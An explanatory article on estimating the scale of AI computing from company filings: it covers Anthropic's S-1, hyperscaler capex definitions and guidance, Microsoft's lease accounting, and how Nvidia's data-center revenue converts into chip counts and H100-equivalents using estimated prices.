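# Estimating the scale of AI computing from company accounts: capital spending, chip sales and supplier filings

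## What company accounts can show about AI computing

Companies train and run AI models in data centers that hold thousands of specialised chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. The number and speed of the chips a company can use determine its computing capacity, or "compute", which limits the size of the models it can train, the experiments its researchers can try and the number of customers it can serve. Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models seldom publish how much compute they have. However, most of their suppliers and landlords are publicly traded companies, which must regularly report their revenue, spending and commitments. Analysts use these figures to estimate how many chips the money bought, where the chips went and what a developer could do with them.

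AI developers disclose little about the computing they use. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* describes a search by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. Its analysts checked the documentation, code pages and papers of the 4,000 most popular models on its platform as of early May 2026 for signs of the chips used in training, and found little. According to press reports, for instance, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its documentation. Only OpenAI among frontier developers has directly disclosed its capacity over time, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes the most detailed public estimates of AI computing capacity. OpenAI reported its capacity in electrical power, with 1.9 gigawatts at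 the end of 2025.

It makes those estimates for researchers and policymakers who want to follow the course of AI, and says they are not intended as financial analysis. One use is in research on export controls. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* uses Epoch AI's data about large groups of chips to examine whether to allow sales of Nvidia's Hopper generation. According to the paper, earlier generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so the number of older chips a country holds still matters after newer ones appear.

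### From the rental bill to the chip factory

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in October 2026 in order to sell shares. In the first half of the year it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts its capital expenditure (capex), meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as land, buildings, servers and chips, at only $482 million, about a nineteenth of the compute and infrastructure expense. Capex gives a roughly accurate picture of how few computers Anthropic owned, but it greatly understates how much computing the company used.

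Anthropic rents its computing power, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also has a series of deals with SpaceX, the rocket company that now develops AI models too. It runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Around the end of September 2026, the company began signing purchase commitments and leases for its own data centers, so its accounts may look different in a year or two.

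The rent next appears as revenue in the cloud companies' accounts. The largest data-center operators, known as hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Cloud companies must publish their revenue, but they usually combine the rent from all their customers. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, never appear as separate lines. SpaceX was an exception. Its May 2026 filing to sell shares named Anthropic as a customer paying $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) through 2029 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The filing made these payments public about five months before Anthropic published its own accounts.

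Cloud companies also report their capex, which covers chips, land, buildings and power equipment, but they rarely list the chips separately. Part of the money goes to server assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy chips and sell them in servers with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. These assemblers report their revenue from servers, not the number of chips inside. The same chip can add to Nvidia's revenue, Dell's revenue and a cloud company's capex, so an analyst who adds the three figures together counts it three times.

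Chip designers come closest to reporting a usable figure. Nvidia, the largest, reports its Data Center division's revenue every quarter and divides it into Compute, mostly chips and servers, and Networking, the cables and switches that connect them. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion was Compute, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Estimates for Google are less direct because it publishes no volumes for the TPU, the custom chip it designs for its own data centers. Broadcom does the TPU's physical design and orders the chips from a manufacturer, so analysts look for Google's payments in the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports.

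That manufacturer is usually TSMC of Taiwan, which also makes most of Nvidia's processors. It produces the silicon dies and joins them to memory in a process called advanced packaging (CoWoS). The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies publish revenue and capital spending, and their managers sometimes comment on capacity, but they do not list chips by customer. Their figures are most useful for setting an upper limit on estimates of chip shipments, because a designer cannot ship more finished chips than its suppliers can package and equip with memory.

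### The documents and how far to trust them

A company listed in the United States files an annual report, Form 10-K, with the SEC, the US securities regulator. The financial statements in it must be audited. The company also files a shorter report for each of the first three quarters, with unaudited statements, according to the SEC's *Form 10-Q*. Most companies issue an earnings release and hold a conference call with investors before either report appears. They also send the release to the SEC, but they "furnish" it instead of "filing" it, which exempts it from one of the provisions on liability for misleading statements, according to Deloitte's *Chapter 6 — Press Releases*. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix report mainly under the rules of their home countries.

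The S-1 is the registration document that a company files before selling shares to the public. It is valuable because it covers years in which the company published no accounts. But it is also a draft, and Anthropic warns on the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the regulator has not judged its accuracy.

| Evidence | Where an analyst finds it | Main weakness |
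|---|---|---|
| Audited figures | Annual report; yearly statements in an S-1 | Up to a year old, and in broad categories |
| Unaudited figures | Quarterly report; earnings release | No full audit |
| Management remarks about the past | Earnings calls, conferences | Rounded, loosely defined |
| Guidance (a company's own forecast) | Earnings releases and calls | Plans change |
| Outside estimates | Analysts' notes, press reports | Methods often unpublished |

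Company accounts are better evidence of spending than of the chip numbers and prices that analysts want to know. Auditors check dollar amounts, but no accounting rule requires a company to count its chips. For the number of chips, and for which models sold in which quarter, analysts depend on what managers choose to mention. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of the company's Blackwell generation at 6 million GPUs, excluding China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so the figure was 3 million by the usual way of counting. Prices are even less certain, since most of them come from analysts and journalists.

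Second-hand accounts of a filing also need care. Tully totals Anthropic's computing contracts at $630 billion. Forlini, writing about the same S-1 for the same magazine a day earlier, gives $542 billion to $567 billion. When summaries differ this much, the analyst has to check the filing to see which contracts each total includes.

Companies may also start publishing figures less often. Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) reports the regulator's 5 May proposal to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented the case that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Less frequent reporting would considerably harm estimates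 of compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which amounts to nearly 60% every six months.

However, more developers now have to publish accounts. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow next year.

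### Measuring capacity and measuring work

Because some AI chips are several times as fast as others, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers now commonly use for training and running models. To convert another chip, the analyst divides its peak 8-bit speed by 1,979 trillion and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Both speeds must be "dense" ones. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation.

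Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power use, and the rest of the servers and the buildings would add to that.

The H100e compares chips by their rated speeds. Real performance also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and newer systems have improved a lot in both. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. The H100e is a reasonable unit for estimating what a company could train, but a worse one for estimating how many users it could serve.

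FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of hardware. One H100 working at its peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Two H100s have twice the FLOP/s, so they perform the same number of FLOP in half a day. In practice, a training run achieves only part of the peak speed, a share called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would perform about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

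### Five questions, in order

To estimate from company accounts what AI training runs are possible, an analyst has to answer five questions: how much companies spent, how many chips that money bought, who owns the chips, who uses them, and what those users could train. Each answer depends on the one before it, as an invented example with round numbers shows.

Suppose a chip designer reports $7 billion of revenue in a quarter, all of it from one type of chip. The accounts then show directly how much buyers spent on that chip. In real cases, the analyst must first subtract revenue from software, networking and other products.

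Analysts estimate the number of chips bought by dividing the amount spent on them by their average selling price. At $35,000 each, $7 billion buys 200,000 chips, and if each is twice as fast as an H100, they amount to 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The price is usually an estimate, so the count is too. Epoch AI gives most of its counts a 90% interval, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the top is typically about twice the bottom. The count covers chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, some of which will not be running for months.

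The next step is to estimate who owns the chips. Suppose press reports and the buyers' capital spending suggest that one cloud company took half of them, or 200,000 H100e. Owners and users are often different organisations (OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on), so the analyst then estimates who rents the machines. If a single developer rents three quarters of this company's share, it can use 150,000 H100e.

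If the developer used all 150,000 chips for one training run lasting 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 150,000 × 1,979 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Errors carry through the same calculation, and errors that look small individually can combine into a large one. If the true price was $42,000, the number of chips and every later figure fall by a sixth. If the developer also rented half of the cloud company's share instead of three quarters, it had about 83,000 H100e, not 150,000.

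The last step needs the most caution, because no developer gives all its chips to one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training of models. The 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example is therefore an upper limit, and a developer that divided its compute as OpenAI did would train a model with well below that amount.

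## Reading cloud companies' capital spending

An analyst can also start with the companies that buy chips instead of those that sell them. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had more than $210 billion of capital spending between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the quarterly tally *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Only part of that money bought AI chips. To estimate how much, the analyst has to know what each company counts as capital spending, which months the figure covers, and how much went to buildings, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

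### What each company counts

A cloud company can buy a data center or lease one. Payments for a purchase appear in its accounts as cash spent on property and equipment. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase, and some companies add its full value to capital spending in the quarter when the lease begins. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and is not included in capital spending.

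Epoch AI found that companies also define capex differently on their earnings calls. Microsoft includes new finance leases, as well as equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta includes repayments on its finance leases but not the value of new ones. Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments.

For January to March 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported total capex of $31.9 billion, cash payments of $30.9 billion and new finance leases of $4.7 billion. The cash and leases add up to $35.6 billion, which is $3.7 billion more than total capex. They differ because total capex counts equipment on delivery while the cash figure counts it on payment, and Microsoft was paying that quarter for equipment that had arrived earlier. In the next quarter the two nearly matched, with $35.8 billion in cash and $5.6 billion in leases against total capex of $41 billion. Microsoft's total capex is therefore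 a better guide than its cash payments to when chips arrived.

To compare companies' capital spending, Epoch AI uses figures from their SEC filings to add cash payments to the value of new finance leases. On this measure, the five hyperscalers' spending grew by 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. Their spending reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Meta and Oracle do not report new finance leases under the standard label, so Epoch AI has to infer them from changes in other balances. The measure also leaves out operating leases, so it understates how much capacity the companies have added.

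Partnerships can keep even more spending out of a company's reported capex. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It will provide 20% of the money, and other investors will provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Meta will lease the buildings for its own use, starting in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's own share will appear in its reported capex.

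### Microsoft's $190 billion plan

In April 2026, Microsoft said it expected to spend roughly $190 billion. According to the transcript of the call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, introduced the figure with the words "for calendar year 2026". Press accounts differed on which twelve months it covered. TechRadar, for example, gave it as the figure for 2026 and then described it as a fiscal-year projection.

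Microsoft's fiscal year 2026, by contrast, ran from July 2025 to June 2026. The company spent $34.9 billion, $37.5 billion, $31.9 billion and $41 billion in its four quarters, or about $145 billion in total. Using $190 billion for fiscal 2026 would have overstated Microsoft's spending by nearly a third. A quick check would have caught the mistake at the time, because only one quarter of the fiscal year remained when Hood spoke. She expected Microsoft to spend a little over $40 billion in that quarter, far too little to bring the total to $190 billion.

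The same problem affects every quarterly figure. Microsoft's quarters line up with calendar quarters, but its "first quarter of fiscal 2027" is July to September 2026. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its quarters straddle calendar quarters, and Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, Oracle's spending from September to November 2025 counts towards the last quarter of 2025.

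Microsoft's forecast then fell twice, for different reasons. In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered it to about $175 billion after deciding that its data centers and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. Under US accounting rules, one way a lease qualifies as a finance lease is by covering most of the asset's useful life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which capex excludes. Hood said the company's investment plans were otherwise unchanged, and CFO Dive reported the $15 billion reduction as an accounting change. The reduction is therefore no reason to lower an estimate of Microsoft's chip purchases.

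The second reduction, in October, did affect chips. Microsoft cut the forecast to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity that it had arranged to use. Some of these contracts for GPU services were delayed until the first half of 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, an automated summary of the call. The delay moves the chips to the next year without cancelling them. It also shows that Microsoft's capex can include chips that another cloud company bought.

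### When components cost more

About $25 billion of the $190 billion came from higher component prices. Without them the same plan would have cost $165 billion, so the price rises added about 15% to the cost without adding any computers. Microsoft spent about $118 billion in calendar 2025. The April plan was 61% higher than that, or 40% higher without the $25 billion (assuming Microsoft was comparing with 2025 prices).

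The effect on computing equipment alone was larger. Chips, servers and memory make up what Microsoft calls short-lived assets, which accounted for about two thirds of its capex in early 2026. Two thirds of $190 billion is $127 billion. If all the price increases fell on this equipment, it would have cost $102 billion at the old prices, and its average price would have risen by about a quarter. The rise was smaller if some of the increases fell on other things, such as electrical equipment.

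Price increases can also explain much of the change from one quarter to the next. In April, Hood expected capex to rise from $31.9 billion to over $40 billion, and attributed roughly $5 billion of the increase, more than half, to component prices. An analyst who divided both quarters' spending by the same cost per chip would have found a jump in chip purchases that mostly reflected higher prices. In the autumn, Microsoft again mentioned the higher cost of memory and storage.

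### Spending to date and guidance

The table gives each company's reported capex and its guidance for 2026, in billions of dollars. The guidance is from Fitzgerald's tally. Microsoft's figures are for calendar years and include new finance leases, Meta's include lease repayments, and the other companies' figures are cash payments.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, as forecast in January | 2026, as forecast in October |
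|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle (years ending in May) | 9 | 7 | 21 | Fiscal-year guidance | Fiscal-year guidance |

For the first four companies, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* gives totals of $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. The 2025 total is slightly higher than the sum of the table's figures because it includes Amazon's finance leases. The four companies' October guidance for 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion. Oracle's guidance covers its fiscal year 2027, which began in June 2026, and FactSet (2026) shows it alongside the other companies' figures for calendar 2026. That is good enough for a chart, but adding the figures would combine periods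 that overlap by only seven months.

By the end of October, the companies had given little beyond general statements about 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Microsoft had said in July that its capex would grow in fiscal 2027, half of which falls in calendar 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027, but this is his own projection, not a sum of company forecasts.

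Guidance for the next quarter is more reliable than guidance for the next year, but by less than one might expect. Microsoft predicted about $30 billion of capital spending for July to September 2025 and spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), so the forecast was 14% too low. A year later it predicted more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion, so that forecast was at least 11% too high.

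Analysts can test a company's annual guidance by subtracting what it has already spent. Microsoft's three reported quarters of 2026 add up to $118 billion, which leaves $52 billion of its $170 billion for the final quarter. This agrees with its quarterly forecast of more than $50 billion. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September and would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance, up from $51 billion in the third. Meta would need to spend $49 billion to $59 billion, up from $35 billion. Both increases are steep, and a delay of a few weeks in deliveries could push much of that spending into 2027.

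Amazon's numbers look odd on the same test. Amazon forecast $220 billion of spending for the year, and Fitzgerald's totals imply that it had spent about $180 billion by September. That leaves $40 billion for the last quarter, about half of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third. Fitzgerald counts finance leases while Amazon's forecast is for cash spending, which may partly explain the gap. Otherwise, Amazon would have to cut its spending sharply or exceed its forecast.

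### Equipment, buildings and warehouses

Companies often divide their capital spending between chips and servers, which wear out or become obsolete in a few years, and buildings, which last for decades. Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

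The split between long-lived and short-lived assets can change quickly. In April to June 2025, more than half of Microsoft's $24.2 billion went on long-lived assets, according to GeekWire, which left at most about $12 billion for short-lived assets such as servers. By July to September 2026, short-lived assets took about three quarters of its $45.2 billion, or about $34 billion, as 陆 (2026) reported from the October call in *微软最新财报出炉*. Microsoft's total capex rose by 87% between the two quarters, but its spending on short-lived assets nearly tripled. Some of that increase came from higher prices, and some probably followed from the earlier construction, since a company has to put up a building before it can fill it with servers.

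Besides AI chips, short-lived equipment includes the ordinary processors and storage that run websites and databases, and replacements for old servers. Hood said in July that customers were increasingly combining AI with other kinds of computing, which makes the two harder to separate even in principle.

Amazon's capital spending poses a further problem because it also pays for the retail business, including warehouses. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Fitzgerald's commentary gives the AWS share as over 73%, but these amounts give 65%. His growth rates imply that the share was about 79% in the previous quarter. Applying that figure to the third quarter would have overstated AWS spending by $11 billion.

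None of these companies publishes the AI share of its capex, so analysts estimate it. CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* puts it at about 75% for the five hyperscalers, or $450 billion out of an expected $602 billion in 2026. The companies' spending guidance has since exceeded that total. The percentage may still be reasonable, but it is one firm's judgement, and small changes in it shift the estimate of AI spending by tens of billions of dollars.

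### How Epoch AI used Microsoft's assets

Epoch AI has tried to get closer to AI purchases by using Microsoft's balance sheet, which lists what the company owns, instead of its capex. The notes to the accounts give the original purchase price of all the property and equipment that Microsoft still has, divided into land, buildings, servers and other categories. This is its gross property and equipment. It follows a simple identity:

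closing balance = opening balance + additions − retirements

If Microsoft scraps old servers that cost $1 billion and buys new ones for the same price, its capex rises by $1 billion but its gross assets do not change. Growth in gross assets therefore leaves out most routine replacement and mainly reflects expansion, which in recent years has largely meant AI.

Epoch AI found that Microsoft's gross assets grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, nearly as much as in the whole of the previous year. Computing equipment made up about $39 billion (57%) of the growth, and buildings about $27 billion (39%). Microsoft began publishing these categories quarterly with its figures for July to September 2025. Meta is the only other hyperscaler to do so, which limits how widely analysts can use the method between annual reports.

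The timing of payments affects this result. Over those six months, Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $16 billion, meaning that it received far more than it paid for. Gross assets include equipment when it arrives, whereas Epoch AI's common capex measure includes it only when it is paid for. The gross asset balance therefore grew by about $3 billion more than capex on that measure. If payments had kept pace with deliveries, the balance would have grown by about $13 billion less than capex, because of retirements.

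Most of the retired assets were probably servers, which wear out sooner than buildings, so the 57% understates the share of new spending that went on computing equipment. Rising prices, by contrast, exaggerate the growth in equipment. If a server that cost $10,000 is replaced by a similar one at $13,000, the balance grows by $3,000 although the company has no more servers. Some of the growth also comes from Microsoft's ordinary cloud business, which is expanding too. The $39 billion is best read as a rough figure for net additions of computing equipment of all kinds, most of it probably for AI.

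### From spending to a number of chips

With these pieces an analyst can make a "top-down" estimate, which starts with total spending and narrows it to chips:

number of chips = capex × AI share × share spent on computing equipment ÷ all-in cost per chip

The all-in cost covers the chip and its share of the server, memory, storage and networking. It excludes the building because the third term already subtracts that cost. The example below applies the formula to the 2026 guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

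| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $720 billion | $740 billion |
| AI share | 65% | 80% |
| AI spending | $468 billion | $592 billion |
| Share spent on computing equipment | 60% | 75% |
| AI computing equipment | $281 billion | $444 billion |
| All-in cost per chip | $70,000 | $45,000 |
| Number of chips | 4.0 million | 9.9 million |

The AI shares range from below to above CreditSights' 75%. The equipment shares range from slightly below Alphabet's 65% to Microsoft's latest figure of three quarters. The costs per chip are assumptions that add between $10,000 and $35,000 for other equipment to the $35,000 chip price in the earlier invented example.

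The high case has about two and a half times as many chips as the low one. The companies' guidance differs by only 3% between the cases, while the AI share and the equipment share each contribute a factor of about 1.25, and the cost per chip a factor of 1.56. A reliable price for a complete server would therefore narrow the estimate much more than another round of earnings calls. The price also has to be from the same year as the spending. If equipment prices have risen by a quarter, as they may have at Microsoft, an analyst who uses last year's cost will count 25% too many chips.

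The formula may give estimates that are too low. AI servers cost much more than ordinary ones, so equipment probably takes a larger share of AI spending than of capex in general, but the example applies the general share to both. On the other hand, the equipment bought in 2026 includes some ordinary processors that run in separate servers alongside AI systems, and the assumed cost per chip may not cover them.

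The analyst also cannot convert the chip count directly into H100 equivalents. Amazon and Google buy large numbers of their own custom chips, which differ from Nvidia's in price and speed, so 4 million chips could represent very different amounts of computing depending on the mix. Capex is more useful for checking estimates made in other ways, as Epoch AI (2026) does when estimating each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's sales.

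## Turning Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips

Nvidia's data-center revenue is a better starting point for a chip count than cloud companies' capital spending, because it excludes spending on buildings, warehouses and other makers' chips. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Applying the method Epoch AI developed for earlier quarters gives about 1.7 million chips, with the computing capacity of about 6 million H100s. Most of the uncertainty in both totals comes from prices, because Nvidia doesn't publish the average price of its chips.

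### The formula

Epoch AI first removes revenue that did not come from chips and servers. It splits the rest between chip generations and divides each part by that generation's average selling price, which is the revenue from a chip divided by the number sold. For each generation:

number of chips = R × c × h × s ÷ p

H100 equivalents = number of chips × k

The analyst then adds up the generations.

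| Symbol | Meaning | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| R | Data-center revenue in the quarter | Earnings release |
| c | Computing's share of R, after removing networking | Nvidia, when it gives the split |
| h | Hardware's share of computing revenue, after removing software and cloud services | Estimate |
| s | The generation's share of hardware revenue | Managers' remarks |
| p | Average selling price | Press reports and analysts |
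| k | The chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's | Technical specifications |

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar year, so the quarter ending in October 2026 is the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Epoch AI uses interpolation to spread the chip counts across months, which gives totals for calendar quarters.

Nvidia's quarters are not all the same length. The company forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. That is 12% more than the $115.8 billion of total revenue in the October quarter, but next quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

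### Removing networking, software and cloud services

Networking's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from 18% in fiscal 2024 to 11% in fiscal 2025, according to annual figures that Epoch AI collected. It was 16% in the quarter to October 2025, when networking brought in $8.19 billion and computing $43.03 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Six months later it had reached 20%. One reason for the increase is that Nvidia now sells most of its chips in racks of 72, which contain a lot of networking equipment.

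In May 2026, Nvidia began dividing its data-center revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, while "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. On the *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer still gave analysts the old split for that quarter "for your models", with $60.4 billion for computing and $14.8 billion for networking.

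For the October quarter, secwatch.observer and Eastmoney's *英伟达第三财季数据中心营收1076亿美元 同比增长110%* (2026) give $60.1 billion for Hyperscale and $47.5 billion for ACIE, but no separate figure for networking. These categories help identify who bought the chips but not how many they bought, because both groups buy chips and networking together. An analyst should check the chief financial officer's written commentary and the full quarterly report for the old split between chips and networking before estimating it.

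Yicai's *英伟达三季度数据中心营收超预期，盘后一度涨近4%* (2026) reports $106 billion of "compute and networking" revenue for the quarter. This appears to be Nvidia's accounting segment of that name, which combines computing and networking sales and roughly matches data-center revenue. An analyst who mistook it for computing revenue alone would overcount chips by about 25%.

No newer split is available, so the example below assumes that computing made up 79% of data-center revenue, slightly less than in April, with a range of 75% to 83%.

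Software and cloud services are a much smaller deduction. They brought in about $2 billion of Nvidia's roughly $100 billion in computing revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of computing revenue. Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back, so excluding the service's revenue leaves few chips uncounted.

### Splitting revenue by chip generation

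Nvidia's managers give enough detail on earnings calls to make a reasonable estimate of each chip generation's share of revenue. The Blackwell generation, for instance, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of data-center revenue. A quarter later it accounted for nearly 70% of computing revenue. Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded version with more memory, made up two thirds of Blackwell sales by October 2025.

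These remarks do not all refer to the same total. Data-center revenue includes networking as well as computing, so an amount equal to a third of data-center revenue is more than a third of computing revenue. The analyst has to convert every share to the same total before comparing quarters.

Old chips can also sell for longer than expected. In spring 2025 Nvidia described the move to Blackwell as nearly complete, yet Epoch AI notes that sales of the H100 and H200, from the older Hopper generation, rose the following quarter. By October 2025 Hopper sales had fallen to about $2 billion a quarter, according to VectorShift, or about 5% of computing revenue.

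Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was the new product in the October 2026 quarter. It generated nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. It is unclear whether that amount includes the networking equipment in each rack. If it does, Rubin's share is $20 billion out of $107.6 billion, or 19%. If it covers only computing hardware, the share is 24% of the smaller total left after the deductions. The example uses 21%, which is between the two.

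The count treats the other 79% as Blackwell Ultra. Some older Blackwell and Hopper chips were probably still selling, but the remarks on this quarter do not include a figure for them. If a fifth of the Blackwell revenue came from the older version at its 2025 price, the count would rise by about 60,000 chips, or less than 4%.

### Why chip prices mislead

Published prices for the same chip vary widely, partly because some include the rest of the server. In May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the eight H100s in a server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and the whole server at about $34,000 per chip. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the higher figure gives 29% fewer chips than dividing by the lower one.

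The right price is somewhere in between, because Nvidia sells both chips and complete servers. When Dell or Supermicro assembles the server, most of the money for the other parts goes to other suppliers. A 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put servers packaged by Nvidia at 20% of its data-center revenue. If a server costs 38% more than its chips, the other parts account for 0.38 ÷ 1.38, or 28%, of its price. The other parts in Nvidia's own servers would then make up less than 6% of data-center revenue, and some of that would already count as networking.

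Large buyers also get discounts. Public listings for H100 servers are usually around $35,000 per chip, but by 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that hyperscalers paid $190,000 for an eight-chip server, or about $24,000 per chip. List prices are a poor guide to Nvidia's average price because so much of its revenue comes from its largest customers.

Prices also change over a chip's life. Epoch AI's range for Hopper chips falls from $27,000–$35,000 in 2023 to $22,000–$30,000 in 2025. The drop would probably have been larger if Nvidia had not introduced the H200, which has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the cost of making the chip. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75%, so a chip sells for about four times what it costs to make. At that margin, the extra memory would add about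 $4,000 to the price.

The H20, a weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, needs a separate price. It sold for about $12,000 in 2024, less than half the price of an H100. Epoch AI attributes about 13% of revenue to it between February 2024 and April 2025. That share of fiscal 2025's $102.3 billion in computing revenue is $13.3 billion, or about 1.1 million H20s, which is close to analysts' estimate of 1 million for 2024. Dividing the same revenue by the H100's price would give fewer than half a million chips.

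Treating Chinese sales as H100 sales undercounts the chips but overstates their computing capacity almost threefold. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. In 2024, a billion dollars bought roughly 82,000 H20s, equal in capacity to about 12,000 H100s, while the same money bought about 35,000 H100s.

This matters less for recent quarters. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift. Nvidia assumed no data-center computing revenue from China in its forecast for the October 2026 quarter, as S&P Global (2026) reported, and it assumes the same for the next quarter. The example leaves out the versions designed for China.

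### Prices for Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

For Blackwell, analysts mostly estimate the price per chip from the price of a full rack. SemiAnalysis put a rack of 72 chips from the first Blackwell version at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue, and other companies supply some of the parts, so Epoch AI uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip.

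Another approach is to estimate a chip's price from its production cost. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip costs about $6,400 to produce, which implies a price of about $26,000 at a 75% margin and $32,000 at 80%. Epoch AI considers this less reliable than the reported prices, because Nvidia does not publish the margin on individual products. Small differences in the assumed margin also have a large effect on the estimated price.

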